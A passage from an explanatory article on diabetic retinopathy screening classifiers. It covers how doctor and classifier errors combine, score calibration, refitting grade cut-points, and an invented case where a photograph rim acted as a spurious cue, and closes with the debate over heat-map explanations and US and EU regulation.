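If the doctor and the classifier tend to miss the same diseased eyes, the doctor's negative reading of a flagged eye is more reassuring, because most of the difficult eyes were not flagged. If they tend to raise the same false alarms, the negative reading is less reassuring, because the doctor wrongly agrees with many of the false flags and the flags the doctor rejects include fewer healthy eyes. With these error rates, the chance of disease in a flagged eye that the doctor reads as negative is between 10% and 31%, however the errors overlap.

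Krause and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether pairs of doctors make errors independently. If the three ophthalmologists had missed disease independently, their majority vote would have missed about 32 of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse DR, and it missed 34. If their false alarms had been independent, the vote would have wrongly called only one or two of the roughly 1,600 other photographs moderate or worse, but it did so for 31. The ophthalmologists evidently raised false alarms on the same photographs, unless the specialists' consensus was wrong about some of them.

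The paper does not give the overlap between a doctor and the classifier. If that overlap is similar to the overlap between doctors, the figure for the invented case is closer to 29% than to 17%.

The ophthalmologist had also seen the heat map before giving an opinion. An implausible highlight at the border of the photograph might make a doctor dismiss the whole result and read the rest of the image less carefully. The doctor's usual error rates would not apply to such a reading, which is another reason to write down a grade before opening the map.

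### The score of 0.81

It matters a great deal whether the score of 0.81 is a probability, because starting from it instead of the 50% changes the result. A chance of 81% means odds of 4.26, which the doctor's negative reading would lower to 0.90, a chance of 47%. That is almost three times the 17% in the example.

The classifier's score probably isn't an accurate probability, because raw scores tend to be overconfident. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the logit by a number T fitted on separate labelled photographs. With T = 2, the logit of 1.45 becomes 0.725 and the score becomes 0.67. In Sulman and colleagues' study, temperature scaling still left the three larger networks miscalibrated by 12 to 15 percentage points. A correction with its own scale and offset for each grade worked much better.

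A corrected score can still be wrong in a new clinic if disease is rarer there. Suppose the developer calibrated the classifier on photographs of which 40% showed referable DR, and a score of 0.81 really meant 81% in that collection. In a clinic with 10%, the odds have to be adjusted for the difference:

odds = 4.26 × (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.40 / 0.60) = 0.71

The same score then means a 42% chance. This assumes that diseased eyes look alike in both places, and so do healthy ones.

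If the rim raises the scores of healthy eyes enough to lower the classifier's specificity at this clinic from 90% to 80%, a flag means a 33% chance of referable DR, and the doctor's negative reading lowers that to about 10%. The tests of the rim therefore affect the decision about the patient, because they show how reliable a flag is. The score of 0.63 without the rim is not a probability either, since nobody has calibrated the classifier on repaired photographs.

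### Different grade boundaries

A doctor and a classifier can detect the same lesions and still assign different grades because they place the boundary between those grades differently. The specialists in Krause and colleagues' study disagreed with one another in this way, for instance over whether numerous haemorrhages in a photograph centred on the macula meant moderate or severe DR. Many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

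In October 2026, Sulman and colleagues reset these boundaries for networks trained without EyePACS photographs. Instead of taking the grade with the highest probability, they calculated an expected grade,

m = Σ_k k × p_k

where p_k is the probability of grade k, and divided the scale at four cut-points. If the probabilities for grades 0 to 4 are 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05, then m is 1.80. With a cut-point of 1.5 between grades 1 and 2, the eye is grade 2. If local graders are slower to call an eye moderate and the fitted cut-point is 1.9, the same eye is grade 1.

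They fitted the cut-points to 200 labelled EyePACS photographs, repeated this with 30 random samples, and tested the result on other EyePACS photographs.

| Network | QWK before | QWK after |
|---|---|---|
| CalibCause, version trained without human ratings of image quality | 0.533 | 0.621 |
| Ordinary network | 0.547 | 0.565 |

The new rule alone cannot explain the larger gain. When the researchers applied it to a network trained on EyePACS photographs, QWK rose by only 0.011. But that network scored about 0.75, so refitting closed less than half of the gap. The rest came from the smaller training set, the different look of the photographs, or both.

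The ordinary network gained only 0.018, and Sulman and colleagues draw no conclusion from the difference because it rests on one dataset and one training run. A clinic should therefore test whether refitting helps its own classifier. A random sample of 200 local photographs may be too small to set a referral threshold. If 10% of them show referable DR, sensitivity is measured on only 20 photographs, and a result of 90% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The clinic could add more photographs of diseased eyes, as long as it corrects for the higher share of disease in the sample when it estimates how many flags will be false.

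Refitting the boundary cannot remove a spurious cue, because the boundary moves equally for every photograph. An eye with the rim would still score higher than an otherwise identical eye without it.

### Deferring the least confident photographs

A clinic can also send the photographs the classifier is least confident about to a person before anyone has disagreed with it. Sulman and colleagues ranked 10,263 test photographs by their best network's confidence and set aside the least confident 20%. Accuracy on the five grades rose from 86.5% for all the photographs to 92.3% for the remaining 80%.

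The network was therefore right on only about 63% of the photographs it would have deferred, and this fifth of the photographs contained slightly more than half of its errors. Human graders would spend their time on the photographs the network most often gets wrong, but they might not do much better, because many of these are probably borderline for people too. The test photographs came from the same three collections as the training photographs, and Sulman and colleagues advise clinics to set the confidence threshold locally.

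Deferring uncertain cases to a person works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. In the invented case, the rim raised the score from 0.63 to 0.81, which made the classifier more confident and the photograph less likely to be deferred. A doctor's objection should therefore trigger a review regardless of the classifier's confidence.

### The patient's left eye

In the invented case, the ophthalmologist checks the photograph again at full resolution and still sees only the dot. The clinic calls the patient back and takes two more photographs with their gaze turned slightly. The dot moves with the vessels, so it is not dust on the lens.

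Another grader, who knows nothing about the dispute, marks the dot as a microaneurysm and also marks a faint hard exudate less than half a millimetre away, inside the patch the heat map highlighted. The specialist who examines the dilated eye confirms both lesions, and the OCT scan shows no macular oedema. The eye is grade 2 on the international scale.

The engineer then edits the version of the photograph without the rim. Replacing the exudate with healthy retina lowers the score from 0.63 to 0.24, while replacing the microaneurysm lowers it only to 0.59. The classifier had relied on a real lesion that the ophthalmologist missed and on a rim that should not have counted. The patient needed the referral, but the developer still has to correct the classifier's reliance on the rim, because the next patient whose photograph has one may have no exudate.

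### The dispute over explanations for single patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors should not rely on explanations of this kind for individual patients. According to the summary by Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, they think explanations can help people understand how a system behaves in general. For a single patient, however, users often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough validation, meaning tests of how well the system performs on new patients.

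Others share their doubts. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that an explanation added afterwards has made a system clearer. *"Just" accuracy?* argues for explanations on grounds of fairness, but first summarises the view of the philosopher London, who puts accuracy first. Doctors already prescribe treatments without knowing how they work, so London sees no reason to hold AI to a stricter standard.

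A study of chest X-rays supports the doubts about heat maps. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that seven heat map methods were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of ten conditions. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-led the study, called the maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to Harvard Catalyst, the university's centre for clinical research. The comparison measured the maps' plausibility but not their faithfulness.

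Cinà and colleagues reply that developers can use both validation and explanation. An explanation can lead a developer to discard an implausible model before an expensive trial begins. They also reject the comparison with drugs, since hospitals let only trained specialists operate complex equipment such as X-ray machines, partly because someone has to recognise when it goes wrong. People misuse explanations, as they misuse p-values, and the remedy for both is better training.

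Their reply about single patients works better for medical records than for photographs. A doctor can judge whether it is sensible for a prediction to depend on a patient's glucose level, but a single pixel has no medical meaning to judge. Cinà and colleagues concede that when a map highlights a kidney, nobody can be sure that the system has recognised a kidney. The same is true of a highlighted exudate, which is why the engineer had to fill it in and run the classifier again.

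Much of the dispute depends on what the explanation is for. A heat map is weak evidence for accepting or rejecting a single referral, and on that question Ghassemi and colleagues have the better case. In the invented case, the second grader found the exudate without the map. The map was still a useful reason to investigate the classifier, because nobody might have tested the rim if the map had not glowed at the border. Cinà and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who check individual explanations can reveal wider faults.

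Validation might not have revealed the classifier's reliance on the rim, because test photographs from the same hospital and screening service would have had the same link between the rim and disease. Validation at a new clinic where the rim was equally common in photographs of healthy and diseased eyes would have shown the loss of accuracy but not its cause.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus on whether explainability is necessary nor a trend over time. According to *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, some authors want fuller explanations for decisions with more serious consequences, and some of them would accept less explanation where the alternative is no specialist at all. That exception could apply to DR screening in places with few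 ophthalmologists.

### Products and legal requirements

Authorised DR systems may give a doctor a result without an explanation. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first autonomous one, IDx-DR. At the time, if a photograph was of adequate quality, the software either reported more than mild DR and recommended a referral, or recommended another screening in 12 months. If a product gives only a result like this, a doctor who disagrees can retake the photograph, ask a second grader or examine the eye, but has no highlighted patch to inspect.

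US rules for this type of software focus on performance. The FDA's 2018 classification requires clinical data on sensitivity and specificity, tests of whether users can operate the product correctly, and training in taking good photographs, but it does not require a heat map.

*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of an FDA-authorised system that its developers had adapted to a cheaper handheld camera with lower contrast and a smaller field of view. The system met all the performance targets set in advance when tested on 626 people with diabetes. The reference standard came from widefield stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans, so it could include disease that the handheld camera did not capture. Diabetic retinal disease was present in 29% of participants, so a clinic where fewer patients have it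 should expect a larger share of its positive results to be false.

In the European Union, DR software must meet existing medical device rules, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Under the amending law from the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament, AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. AI medical devices remain in this category, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

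As adopted in 2024, the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. A person must also be able to override the output, and the system's design must help that person stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. The Act does not prescribe heat maps or any other method of explanation.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), moved the start date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

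The rules may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the medical device rules the main framework for AI devices, which could alter how the AI Act's duties apply to them. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee approved revisions to the device rules. As of early December 2026, the revisions are not yet law.
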